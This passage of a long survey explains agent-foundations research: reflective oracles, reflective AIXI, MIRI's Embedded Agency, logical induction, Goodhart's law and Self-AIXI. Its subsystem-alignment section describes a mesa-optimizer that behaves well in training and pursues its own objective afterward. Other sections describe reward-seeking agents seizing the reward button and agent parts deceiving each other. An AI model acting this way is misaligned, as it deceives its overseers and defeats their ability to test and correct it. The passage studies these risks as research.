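- If *q* is less than ½, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, so *q* would have to be 1, which is a contradiction.
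- If *q* is greater than ½, the machine outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, so *q* would have to be 0, which is also a contradiction.
- If *q* is exactly ½, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time. The definition then allows any answer, including a coin flip.

So the oracle must answer this query by flipping a fair coin. If the machine queries the oracle at 0.3 instead of ½, the same reasoning gives *q* = 0.7. The machine can't avoid this by first determining its exact output probability. Queries at different values of *p* can narrow the probability down to any desired precision, but no finite number of queries can confirm an exact tie.

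### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle has to answer infinitely many queries consistently, including queries about machines that consult it about other machines. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to prove that this is possible.

A table could list the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the probability that each machine outputs 1. The machines' output probabilities determine which answers the definition requires, and the oracle's answer probabilities determine what the machines output. Most tables are inconsistent with these results. A consistent table is called a fixed point, and its answers form a reflective oracle.

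For the machine that does the opposite, we can graph this with the listed probability *q* on the horizontal axis and the answer probability that the definition requires on the vertical axis. The graph is at 1 to the left of ½ and at 0 to the right. A fixed point is where the graph meets the diagonal, on which the two probabilities are equal. If the graph jumped from 1 to 0, it could miss the diagonal. But at ½ the oracle may answer 1 with any probability, which adds a vertical line joining the two pieces, and the diagonal crosses that line at ½.

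Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this idea to many dimensions, and John Nash used it in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. The table has infinitely many entries, so the proof for reflective oracles needs an infinite-dimensional version. The proof shows that an oracle exists but gives no method for finding one.

### Nash equilibria from ordinary programs

Fallenstein and colleagues used the oracle to build agents that choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Each agent has a model of what would happen after each action, and that model may contain other agents of the same kind. Let *u*₀ and *u*₁ be the expected utilities of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A helper machine outputs 1 with probability

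$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}$$

The helper's probability is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds ½ and takes the action the oracle returns. It makes a single query and never simulates the other agents, so there is no infinite regress. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm.

In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let *g* and *h* be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player's helper outputs 1 with probability *h*, and the second player's helper does so with probability 1 − *g*. The first player therefore chooses heads for certain if *h* is above ½ and tails for certain if *h* is below ½. The second player chooses tails for certain if *g* is above ½ and heads for certain if *g* is below ½. Both conditions hold only when *g* and *h* are ½, which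 is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

These agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. Classical game theory needs an explicit list of players, but here the players are ordinary parts of the world program, with no more special status than rocks or clouds.

The result answers only half of Yudkowsky's 2003 objection about copies. An agent with a reflective oracle can represent its copy in full, but the agents in this construction follow causal decision theory. Suppose action 1 is to defect, utility is the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoff divided by 5, and the copy cooperates with probability *p*. The helper then outputs 1 with probability 0.6 + 0.1*p*. This is always above ½, so both copies defect. Wyeth suggests an agent that also learns from its own actions might use a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle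 against its copies, but has not studied the idea.

### A predictor among its own hypotheses

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, applied the oracle to learning. Ordinary Solomonoff induction considers programs that may run forever, so it needs more computing power than any of its hypotheses. With a reflective oracle, one can replace each machine *M* with a version that almost surely stops:

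1. Start with *p* = ½ and flip a coin.
2. On heads, ask the oracle about *M* at *p* and output its answer.
3. On tails, ask the oracle the same question. If it answers 1, raise *p* to the middle of the remaining interval above it. If it answers 0, lower *p* to the middle of the interval below. Then flip the coin again.

If *M* outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle's successive answers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on. The new machine outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which adds up to 0.7. If *M* sometimes runs forever, the new machine still gives each output at least as often as *M* does.

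To predict the next bit, reflective Solomonoff induction draws one of these machines at random and computes the probability that the machine would have produced the data so far. It keeps the machine with that probability and otherwise draws again. Once it keeps a machine, it outputs that machine's next bit. The procedure runs on a machine with access to the oracle, so the procedure is one of its own hypotheses.

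The predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones in every environment that such a machine can compute. One of these environments always outputs the bit that the predictor considers less likely, and there the predictor learns to give each bit a probability of ½. Fallenstein and colleagues pointed out that anyone could build this kind of environment around a real predictor.

They defined reflective AIXI in the same way. Its hypotheses include worlds with other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in such a world, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium.

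A reflective oracle also removes the paradox from the environment that Leike and Hutter used to prove AIXI incomputable. That environment rewards the agent only after the agent acts differently from a copy of itself. The copy can use the same oracle as the agent, but its random answers are independent of the agent's. An agent that knows this environment and has two actions prefers the one its copy is less likely to take. The only consistent solution is for both to choose between the actions with equal probability, so the agent differs from its copy with probability ½ in each cycle and soon receives the reward.

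### An oracle that a program can approximate

Hutter listed the grain-of-truth problem among the open questions of universal AI in 2009. The 2016 paper solved it by considering all environments that a machine with a given reflective oracle can compute. This class includes the agent's own Bayesian mixture of environments, and the best policy for that mixture is also computable with the oracle. Leike writes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that the environment may contain other Bayesian agents "of equal power".

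Leike and colleagues also showed that some reflective oracle is limit computable, using a program that searches through partial oracles. A partial oracle at level *k* covers only the first *k* queries on a numbered list, and its answer probabilities are multiples of 1/2^*k*. At level 3, for example, each of three queries has nine possible values, so there are 729 candidates. The program checks a candidate by running the machines in those queries for *k* steps. If the candidate passes, the program looks for a more precise one at the next level that nearly agrees with it. If none exists, the program goes back and tries another candidate.

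Since a reflective oracle exists, some path through this search continues forever. Each level has finitely many candidates, so the program changes its choice at that level only a finite number of times. Its answers eventually settle, although nobody can tell when.

Reflective oracles therefore cannot serve as halting oracles, because their random answers contain too little information. Wyeth and Hutter consider the result a main reason to take reflective AIXI seriously, because it gives the agent an algorithm that one can stop at any time for a provisional answer. For AIXI itself, researchers have shown this only if the agent may choose slightly suboptimal actions. Reflective AIXI doesn't need this allowance, because the oracle can break exact ties at random.

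### When the game is unknown

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play if the agents also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues gave an example with Matching Pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but both have dogmatic priors. Each believes that any departure from its strategy will probably lead to a reward of 0 forever, so neither tries one and finds out that this is false.

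Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, avoids this trap by making agents explore. Each agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, in any computable game and for every ε, the probability that each agent is within ε of its best response approaches 1. The agents don't have to know the game, or even that other agents exist.

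The theorem's standard for each agent is what that agent can still achieve from its current position. An agent whose exploration has permanently ruined its prospects can therefore meet the standard by doing anything. The agents also don't necessarily learn how to act in situations that never arise.

### The 2025 paper and the impossibility theorems

The 2016 paper also stated that Bayesian agents in a known, repeated game would converge as Kalai and Lehrer predicted, but it did not construct the required class of strategies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) supplied the construction and the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Two of the 2016 paper's three authors, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, also co-authored the 2025 paper.

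The class contains every strategy that a machine with the shared oracle can compute, including a mixture that gives all of them positive weight. Each player uses this mixture as its belief about every opponent and plays a best response to it. That best response is also in the class, so every player's belief gives positive weight to the others' actual strategies, which is called a grain of truth. The players don't have to assume that their opponents are rational, and they don't need Thompson sampling. In Matching Pennies, players who care mostly about the next round eventually choose heads and tails about equally often.

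Earlier theorems had suggested that this was impossible. John Nachbar had proved that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can satisfy certain conditions all at once. One condition is that every random strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class that chooses only actions the random strategy takes with at least some fixed probability.

The new class violates this condition. One of its strategies uses the oracle in round *t* to do the opposite of what the *t*-th machine on a list would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, so in some round it chooses an action that the first strategy would never take in that round.

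Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave a different argument. A rational player randomizes in Matching Pennies only if heads and tails are exactly equal in value. Adding a small random real number to the payoffs means that exact ties almost never happen. The players then stop randomizing, and either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit a predictable opponent.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. The oracle also assigns the missing probability of machines that run forever, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the two values exactly equal. The reply is sound, but it shows that the oracle both answers questions about the players and makes their beliefs compatible.

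### A joint result

This work is the clearest shared success of MIRI and universal-AI researchers to come out of the dispute over AIXI. Critics at MIRI had said that AIXI couldn't reason about equally powerful agents, and they invented the oracle to fix this. Universal-AI researchers contributed the Bayesian mixture, the classification of uncomputable problems and the theorem that Thompson sampling eventually acts optimally. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the solution as the joint work of Leike, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and two MIRI researchers. Hutter commented on the 2016 paper and co-wrote the 2025 one.

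Both sides could accept the theorems without giving up their general views of AIXI. Researchers at Google have since built on the theorems. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, call reflective oracles a "landmark mathematical construction" and use them for agents that predict their own actions.

### What the oracle leaves out

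In their 2015 talk, Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledged that the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles. Real predictors will be uncertain about mathematical facts, including what other predictors will compute, whereas the oracle answers such questions immediately. A program can approximate the oracle, but the proof puts no limit on how long this takes. Wyeth no longer believes the theory of AIXI can directly explain how an agent should use limited computing power. An agent as powerful as AIXI has no use for a calculator or scratch paper, so the theory doesn't explain when a weaker agent should use them.

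There are also many reflective oracles, and they can lead to different actions. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. One oracle leads both drivers to keep left, another leads both to keep right, and a third makes each of them choose at random. If one driver uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, each confidently mispredicts the other's move and they crash.

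The theorems therefore require all players to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. They leave open whether any reflective oracle is more natural than the others.

Reflective AIXI also doesn't account for damage to itself. Its hypotheses still take the agent's actions as input. The agent can model a machine exactly like its own, but nothing in its formula identifies that machine as the source of its choices. Wyeth gives the example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. An AIXI-like robot might keep going back, planning to behave properly this time. It could learn that something in the room interferes with its actions,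 as with the magnet that erases a door code, but the oracle doesn't help it recognize that its own reasoning is at risk. Self-AIXI, a later variant, predicts its own actions, as joint AIXI does.

The oracle also does not explain self-improvement. Reflective AIXI can already query the oracle about any machine in its class, so a faster processor would not improve its decisions.

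## Embedded agency in 2018: one problem seen from four sides

By 2018 MIRI's researchers had separate lines of work on induction, choice, self-trust and goals. That year two of them, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, presented these as parts of a single problem in *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts first released in text and hand-drawn versions. According to MIRI, a lightly rewritten version appeared as a paper in early 2019, and Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated all versions in August 2020.

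### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant begin with two characters. One is Alexei, whose mathematical counterpart is AIXI. Alexei is playing a video game, which for him is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. His mind is large enough to hold all of every game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, but he knows what each button would do in each of them. He never has to think about his own brain.

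Emmy lives in the world she acts on. Her choice is one more fact about that world, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. Her mind is too small to hold even one complete hypothesis about her surroundings. She can improve herself, but she might damage her goals in the process. Emmy differs from Alexei in four ways:

- She has no well-defined input and output channels.
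- She is smaller than her environment.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself.
- She consists of parts similar to those of the environment.

Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the features on this list as separate, because they depend on each other. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts she can change. If the world is much larger than she is, it may contain copies of her, which would make it unclear which outputs are hers. The list led them to four subproblems, which overlap in the same way.

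Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI as "a bit of a foil" but also as an inspiration. They feel they really understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well. They object to AIXI because it achieves intelligence by being much bigger than its world, which removes the difficulties they want to study. The fact that nobody can run AIXI would not be enough reason for them to object. They compare themselves to a theorist whose abstract model a programmer rejects as too slow, when the theorist only meant to use it to understand something that also matters for programs people do run.

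### Decision theory

Most theories of choice start with a function that scores every action, then pick the action with the highest score. The first subproblem is how an agent can choose well without such a function. Work on this subproblem continues the work on copies that Yudkowsky began in 2003 and the updateless decision theory that Dai published in 2009. Its central example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that can prove facts about itself takes a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill.

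The right answer to such puzzles is usually obvious to the person who writes them down. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because the writer, in describing the problem, has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where different agents can be put. An agent inside the world cannot observe how the world would respond to a different agent in its place.

A card game illustrates a further difficulty. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants *p* to be small. Bob does best by stating his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice reasons.

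| Alice's strategy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Never show a card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

Suppose Alice draws a low card. Showing it saves her 25 cents. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will know her card is high whenever she doesn't show it. She does better on average if she never shows a card, even a low one. An updateless agent does this because it follows the plan that looked best before it saw the card. The game has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, in which an agent pays $100 after a coin flip because its willingness to pay would have earned it a reward if the coin had landed the other way.

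Updateless decision theory works here because Alice can list both cards in advance. In general, the agent's earlier self must foresee every situation that may arise. Alexei can do that, since he starts with every possible game in his head. Emmy has to think of new possibilities as she goes along, so her earlier self doesn't know enough to make all her decisions. A better decision theory would not help her without an account of how an agent can represent a world larger than itself.

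### Models smaller than the world

The second subproblem, embedded world-models, covers two earlier problems, naturalized induction and the grain-of-truth problem. An agent smaller than its world usually cannot include the true environment among its hypotheses, so the realizability assumption fails.

Demski and Garrabrant are careful about what this costs. A Bayesian reasoner is like someone who listens to many experts and trusts each in proportion to past success. If the reasoner starts by giving an expert *h* the trust π(*h*), its total loss exceeds that expert's by at most

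$$\log\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

where the loss in each round is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. With an initial trust of one in a thousand, the difference is never more than about 10 bits. This holds even if every expert is wrong. AIXI therefore doesn't have to assume that the world is computable in order to predict as well as any computable predictor.

Other guarantees do fail without realizability. Suppose a reasoner has only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds in favor of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them. When heads are 10 ahead, the reasoner favors the first hypothesis by 1,024 to 1. Later, tails will be 10 ahead, and it will favor the second by the same odds. It goes back and forth forever, often nearly certain of something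 false. Estimates of averages, hidden causes and causal structure can also go wrong, and the known optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability.

Reflective oracles restore realizability for agents that model each other, but only for agents with unlimited computing power. A Bayesian generally needs realizability to guarantee that its beliefs converge, as MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) explains. In the essay "Radical Probabilism", Demski instead describes good reasoning that doesn't depend on Bayesian updating and asks for convergence without realizability.

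A small agent could also know the truth in compressed form, such as the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, but be unable to work out most of what follows from it. Uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes is called logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for it, because if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because the sum can't be true while the claim about the digit is false. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of the sum, without doing any calculation.

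Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A computable reasoner that starts with rough probabilities and corrects them whenever it finds a new proof therefore has no correct hypothesis to converge on, and its beliefs can swing back and forth, as in the coin example.

### Logical induction

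The program's main positive result on logical uncertainty came two years before the sequence. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices on a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day the reasoner publishes its prices, while a slow theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements. A trader is a rule for buying and selling at these prices that a computer can carry out reasonably fast (in polynomial time). The trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit, and the paper proves that a computable one exists. Suppose there is no fast way to predict distant digits of π. If the reasoner kept selling shares in "this digit is a 7" for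 5 cents, a trader could keep buying them. About one in ten would pay $1, for an average profit of 5 cents per share, so the reasoner has to learn to charge about 10 cents. A trader could also profit from a price that kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents by buying low and selling high, so the price of every statement must eventually settle.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, lists twelve properties that logicians and philosophers had asked of a good reasoner. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues write that they designed logical inductors to have only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit in practice. The other ten follow. For example, the reasoner expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones, and in the limit, its beliefs give every finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction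 of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it.

This is strong evidence that the criterion captures something real about reasoning, since nobody put the ten properties in by hand. But Emmy can't use it to decide what to believe by tomorrow. Garrabrant and colleagues state that their algorithm wastes resources, that the bounds on how fast it learns are poor, and that it doesn't decide what to think about. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, which is also an ideal and not a practical method.

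### Tables, chairs and atoms

A small agent also needs models in terms of large objects such as tables and chairs, and it has to switch to a more detailed model when the rough one isn't good enough. If the models contradict each other, the agent has to determine whether the contradiction comes from a harmless approximation or a serious error. Soares's problem of finding diamonds inside a new theory of physics is a special case. Demski and Garrabrant observe that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models. This may be why people keep their values when their theory of physics changes, as when someone learns that a chair is mostly empty space and still wants to sit on it.

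Demski and Garrabrant are less sure about bridge hypotheses, which connect an agent's experiences to physical events. In this approach, the agent first describes a world as if from outside and then looks for itself in it. They think this may be a strange thing to do, and they don't imagine babies learning this way.

### Robust delegation

An agent that is too weak for its task can build a stronger one or become stronger itself. The third subproblem, robust delegation, is how the first agent can make sure that its successor pursues the same goals. The first agent has all the power because it decides what to build, but the successor will be much more intelligent. MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, the web version of this part, compares the situation to royal succession and to organizations that lose sight of their purpose. Both a person building an AI and an AI that rewrites itself face this problem.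 The two cases are much the same for an embedded agent, because its future self is also part of the environment.

Much of this comes from earlier work on self-modification. An agent should be able to trust its future self without predicting each of its moves, just as a traveler can plan a route through a new city without planning every step. This is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and agents that rely on formal proof face the Löbian obstacle when they attempt it. Updateless decision theory makes the problem harder because the earlier, less capable self must choose an action for every possible observation. With 10 possible actions and 20 possible observations, it must choose among 10²⁰ combinations.

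### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The first agent may also be unable to say exactly what it wants. It then has to give its successor a measurable proxy that usually correlates with the real goal. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways this can happen, following a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Garrabrant.

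In the regressional form, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score partly selects for noise. Suppose that the quality of job candidates has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a bad test adds or subtracts 10 points at random. A candidate who scores −8 is then a better choice than one who scores 9. A score of −8 means a quality of either 2 or −18, and a score of 9 means a quality of either −1 or 19. Since −18 and 19 are practically impossible, the candidates' qualities are almost certainly 2 and −1. Bayesian reasoning solves this case, provided that the employer is right about how quality and errors are distributed.

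In the extremal form, strong optimization leads to cases unlike any in which the proxy worked. Two painkiller tablets may help more than one, but fifty may be fatal. In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain. In the adversarial form, other agents manipulate the proxy for their own purposes. Demski and Garrabrant expect the four forms to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial as optimization increases, so success against a mild form is little evidence of success against the others.

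One partial remedy for the extremal form is a quantilizer, an agent that deliberately limits how hard it optimizes. It starts with a set of plans that are safe on average, such as plans people normally make, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction *f*. If the proxy overestimates plans in the whole set by at most *c* on average, it overestimates plans in the top fraction by at most *c*/*f* on average. This bound covers the worst case, in which all the error is at the top. With an average error of $10, choosing from the best 10% of plans limits the expected overestimate to $100, and choosing from the best 1% limits it to $1,000. Choosing from a smaller top fraction is therefore riskier, and somebody still has to supply the trusted set. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build its successors as quantilizers.

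### Pointing to values

None of this would matter if the successor optimized the real goal. AIXI learns its goal from a reward signal, so it has reason to seize the button that produces the signal, which was part of Dai's objection in 2002. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that Demski and Garrabrant call observation-utility maximizers. Such an agent predicts what will happen and evaluates that with its current utility function, instead of predicting what reward it will receive. If the function counts clean rooms, a plan to tamper with the function gets a low score because it leaves the rooms dirty. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that this one change makes the problem vanish, after people had tried many ways to keep reward-seeking agents from tampering.

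The designer still has to specify the utility function. An agent that learns it from people has to identify people correctly, and it may find that they are easier to satisfy after they take a drug that makes them want only the drug. Demski and Garrabrant summarize the pattern as "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." They want a way to refer to human values that gives the agent no reason to change them.

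One of the more promising ideas came from universal-AI researchers. In 2017 Everitt, Hutter, Legg and two colleagues compared ways of giving an agent feedback. If the agent gets feedback about a situation only while in that situation, one that corrupts the feedback can receive a high rating. If the feedback comes from other situations, the agent can sometimes learn the true values even though some of the feedback is corrupt.

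### Subsystem alignment

The fourth subproblem is how to build one agent out of parts that don't work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent in which one part forms beliefs and another acts on them, with the acting part judged by how well things seem to be going. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the belief-forming part, it may find it easier to deceive that part than to improve the world. A design should therefore not depend on its parts being equally capable.

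An agent may deliberately give some of its parts their own goals. An agent that builds houses may assign the stairs to a subsystem, which should pursue better stairs only insofar as they make a better house. But if the subsystem has to understand everything about houses, the agent has gained nothing by dividing the work.

Other parts arise by accident. People who can't write a good translation program can search through a huge number of programs for one that translates well, which is roughly what machine learning does. If the task is hard enough, the program they find may itself search for ways to achieve some objective. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a mesa-optimizer and the search that found it the base optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's objective has to be useful for the original one, at least on the examples used for selection, but it will probably be simpler and so may differ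 elsewhere. If the original goal is to make pizza, the program's objective might be to knead dough. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction but produced humans, who want many other things and sometimes use contraception.

A mesa-optimizer that understands its situation might behave well during training to survive, and pursue its own objective afterward. Demski and Garrabrant use a simplified case to show how hard it is to rule this out by testing. Someone wants a program that only prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. The person can run programs but can't understand their code. Some programs of *L* bits print 1 for a long time and then print 0. Let BB(*L*) be the longest such delay. The person has to watch an *L*-bit program for more than BB(*L*) steps to be certain from testing alone that it is safe.

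BB(*L*) grows faster than any function a computer could calculate. If a program could calculate an upper limit on the delay, one could run any program for that long and conclude that it would never print 0 if it hadn't done so yet. Turing's work on the halting problem rules out such a test. Averaging over programs doesn't help much, because there are only about 2^*L* programs of length *L*, and BB(*L*) divided by 2^*L* still outgrows every computable function. Allowing only fast programs fails too, because a slightly longer program can wait far longer before it prints the 0.

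This argument covers arbitrary programs and a tester who can't read any code. It shows that good behavior in tests cannot, in general, rule out a program that waits and then misbehaves, though not that training is likely to produce one. It is also a reason to work on making programs understandable, which Demski and Garrabrant include under subsystem alignment as "transparency".

### Compared with the 2014 agenda

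Most of the list was four years old. On December 23, 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced a report on the research MIRI considered most useful for making advanced AI safe. That report, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), already described an intelligent machine as "embedded within and computed by a complex universe". They later revised it under the title *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It covers six topics and sets many specific problems apart from the text.

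| 2014 topic | Place in the 2018 list |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Renamed embedded world-models |
| Decision theory | Kept, with more on updateless reasoning |
| Logical uncertainty | Now part of embedded world-models |
| Vingean reflection | Now part of robust delegation |
| Error-tolerant designs | Mostly gone, though corrigibility is under robust delegation |
| Value learning | Now part of robust delegation |
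| (none) | Subsystem alignment |

Corrigibility means that an agent accepts correction from its designers even though its goals give it a reason to resist. Two narrower problems about error tolerance no longer appear in the 2018 text. One was to find a utility function that lets people switch an agent's preferences on demand, without giving the agent any reason to cause or prevent the switch. The other was to keep an agent's impact on the world small. The text also doesn't separately discuss how to act under moral uncertainty. These omissions don't mean that MIRI had lost interest, because Taylor and colleagues (2016) had explored eight topics in value specification and error tolerance for machine learning in a second agenda, including how to avoid large side effects.

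The four forms of Goodhart's law were a new way to organize worries already in the 2014 agenda, which gave the example of a machine that learns from pictures of happy people and then builds simple animated figures that look happy.

The reasons for choosing the problems also changed. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were working on, that were especially useful for safety, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. Demski and Garrabrant started from what seemed most confusing. When a reader asked how much of AI safety the new frame covered, Garrabrant declined to say, not wanting to appear to justify the research. In the comments on *Embedded Agents*, the opening post, Garrabrant called the frame basically a "refactoring" of the earlier agenda, with one central goal instead of what looked like independent problems.

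### Does subsystem alignment come from the critique of AIXI?

Decision theory, world-models and robust delegation all have precursors in the dispute over AIXI. The evidence that subsystem alignment does too is much weaker. MIRI's reading list for the sequence begins with Hutter's 2012 survey, and its section on world-models includes work by Soares, Leike, and Orseau and Ring. The section on subsystem alignment lists nine works, none of them mainly about AIXI. They include Yudkowsky's article on "optimization daemons", an earlier name for mesa-optimizers, and a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on the risks of learned optimization.

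The problem can also arise with a Cartesian boundary in place. If engineers sealed a chess program in a box, with its moves as the only outputs and its opponent's moves as the only inputs, training could still produce a program with an objective other than winning. Putting Alexei back outside his world would not help if he found his strategies by searching through programs he didn't understand.

Alexei can treat himself as an indivisible atom, and AIXI's formula likewise picks the best action in a single step. In the anvil problem, an agent doesn't know it has parts. Once critics insist that an agent has parts, it is natural to ask whether those parts will cooperate. Demski and Garrabrant also mention "benign induction", which concerns predictors whose hypotheses may themselves contain agents. AIXI could have this problem because its hypotheses include every program. The problem would come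 from how AIXI searches for predictions, not from its being outside its world.

A closer precursor appears in the 2014 agenda, where Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for don't conclude that contraception is wrong. They used this to argue that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without sharing them. In 2018, evolution was the main example of an optimizer that produces other optimizers. Subsystem alignment therefore seems to come mainly from worries about giving machines the right goals and about powerful search. The critique of AIXI explains why an agent has parts, but not why those parts would have goals of their own.

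### Less confusion, and how to tell

Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* that people currently think about agents with the wrong basic concepts, since those concepts stop working once the agent is part of the world. They don't claim that each puzzle corresponds to a particular accident, but they consider it dangerous to build powerful systems with such concepts, and unlikely that ordinary work on more capable systems will clear up all the confusion. They compare their research to science rather than engineering, because it starts from what is puzzling and collects insights until making AI safe becomes more manageable. In the afterword, *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), MIRI adds that working from curiosity also has a practical advantage, because people who look only for useful results are tempted to rely on shaky assumptions to reach a conclusion sooner.

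The 2014 agenda had defended theory with an example from chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play by searching a tree of possible moves. No program can search the whole tree, but Shannon's description makes clear what practical programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that would do the same for intelligence in general.

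Shannon knew what it meant to win at chess, but researchers have no comparable test for when they are no longer confused about agency. The 2018 frame covers choice, knowledge, trust and inner conflict, so almost any insight can count as progress. Some of the problems from 2014 were easier to judge, such as finding a utility function that makes an agent indifferent to a switch in its preferences. Others required only a "satisfactory" theory, so the difficulty is older than the 2018 frame.

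Individual parts of the program do have tests. A theory of counterfactuals has to lead the agent to take the $10, and a theory of trust has to avoid both the obstacle created by Löb's theorem and endless procrastination. For logical uncertainty, however, Garrabrant and colleagues admitted in 2016 that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution, so they listed properties that a solution should have and found one criterion, logical induction, that implied them. The 2018 text still calls the result "an early attempt", even though it has every property on the list.

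AIXI provides a standard for the whole subject, since Demski and Garrabrant want to understand Emmy as well as they understand Alexei. With this standard, they can explain why a proposed theory fails, even if they can't say in advance what would make one succeed. For example, Orseau and Ring had already written an equation for an agent that its environment computes, but Demski and Garrabrant were not satisfied with it because it evaluates the agent from the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer outside the world.

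A reader of the 2014 agenda, commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The reader thought that safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Subsystem alignment is the easiest part of the 2018 list to study with prototypes, because researchers can train a system and look for objectives that nobody intended. A prototype helps less with the five-and-ten problem, since ordinary programs already take the $10.

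## Universal-AI research takes up the problem: agents that predict their own actions

AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as input and don't explain where they come from. The simplest way to remove this Cartesian boundary is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Since 2023, researchers in universal AI have designed several agents that do this, and Hutter co-wrote most of the papers.

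### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their motive was efficiency, since AIXI searches through every possible future and repeats the search from scratch each cycle. Game-playing programs such as MuZero waste less computation because they train a network to predict the moves that a search would find. Self-AIXI is an idealized agent that relies on such predictions as far as possible.

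It has two separate mixtures. One, ξ, covers possible environments, as in AIXI. The other, ζ, is a self-model. It covers policies that the agent might be following, and gains accuracy as the agent observes its own actions. After a history *h*, Self-AIXI chooses

$$a=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where *Q* is the expected future reward if the agent takes action *a* now and then behaves as ζ predicts. AIXI picks the best action for every later cycle too, but Self-AIXI does so only for the next one.

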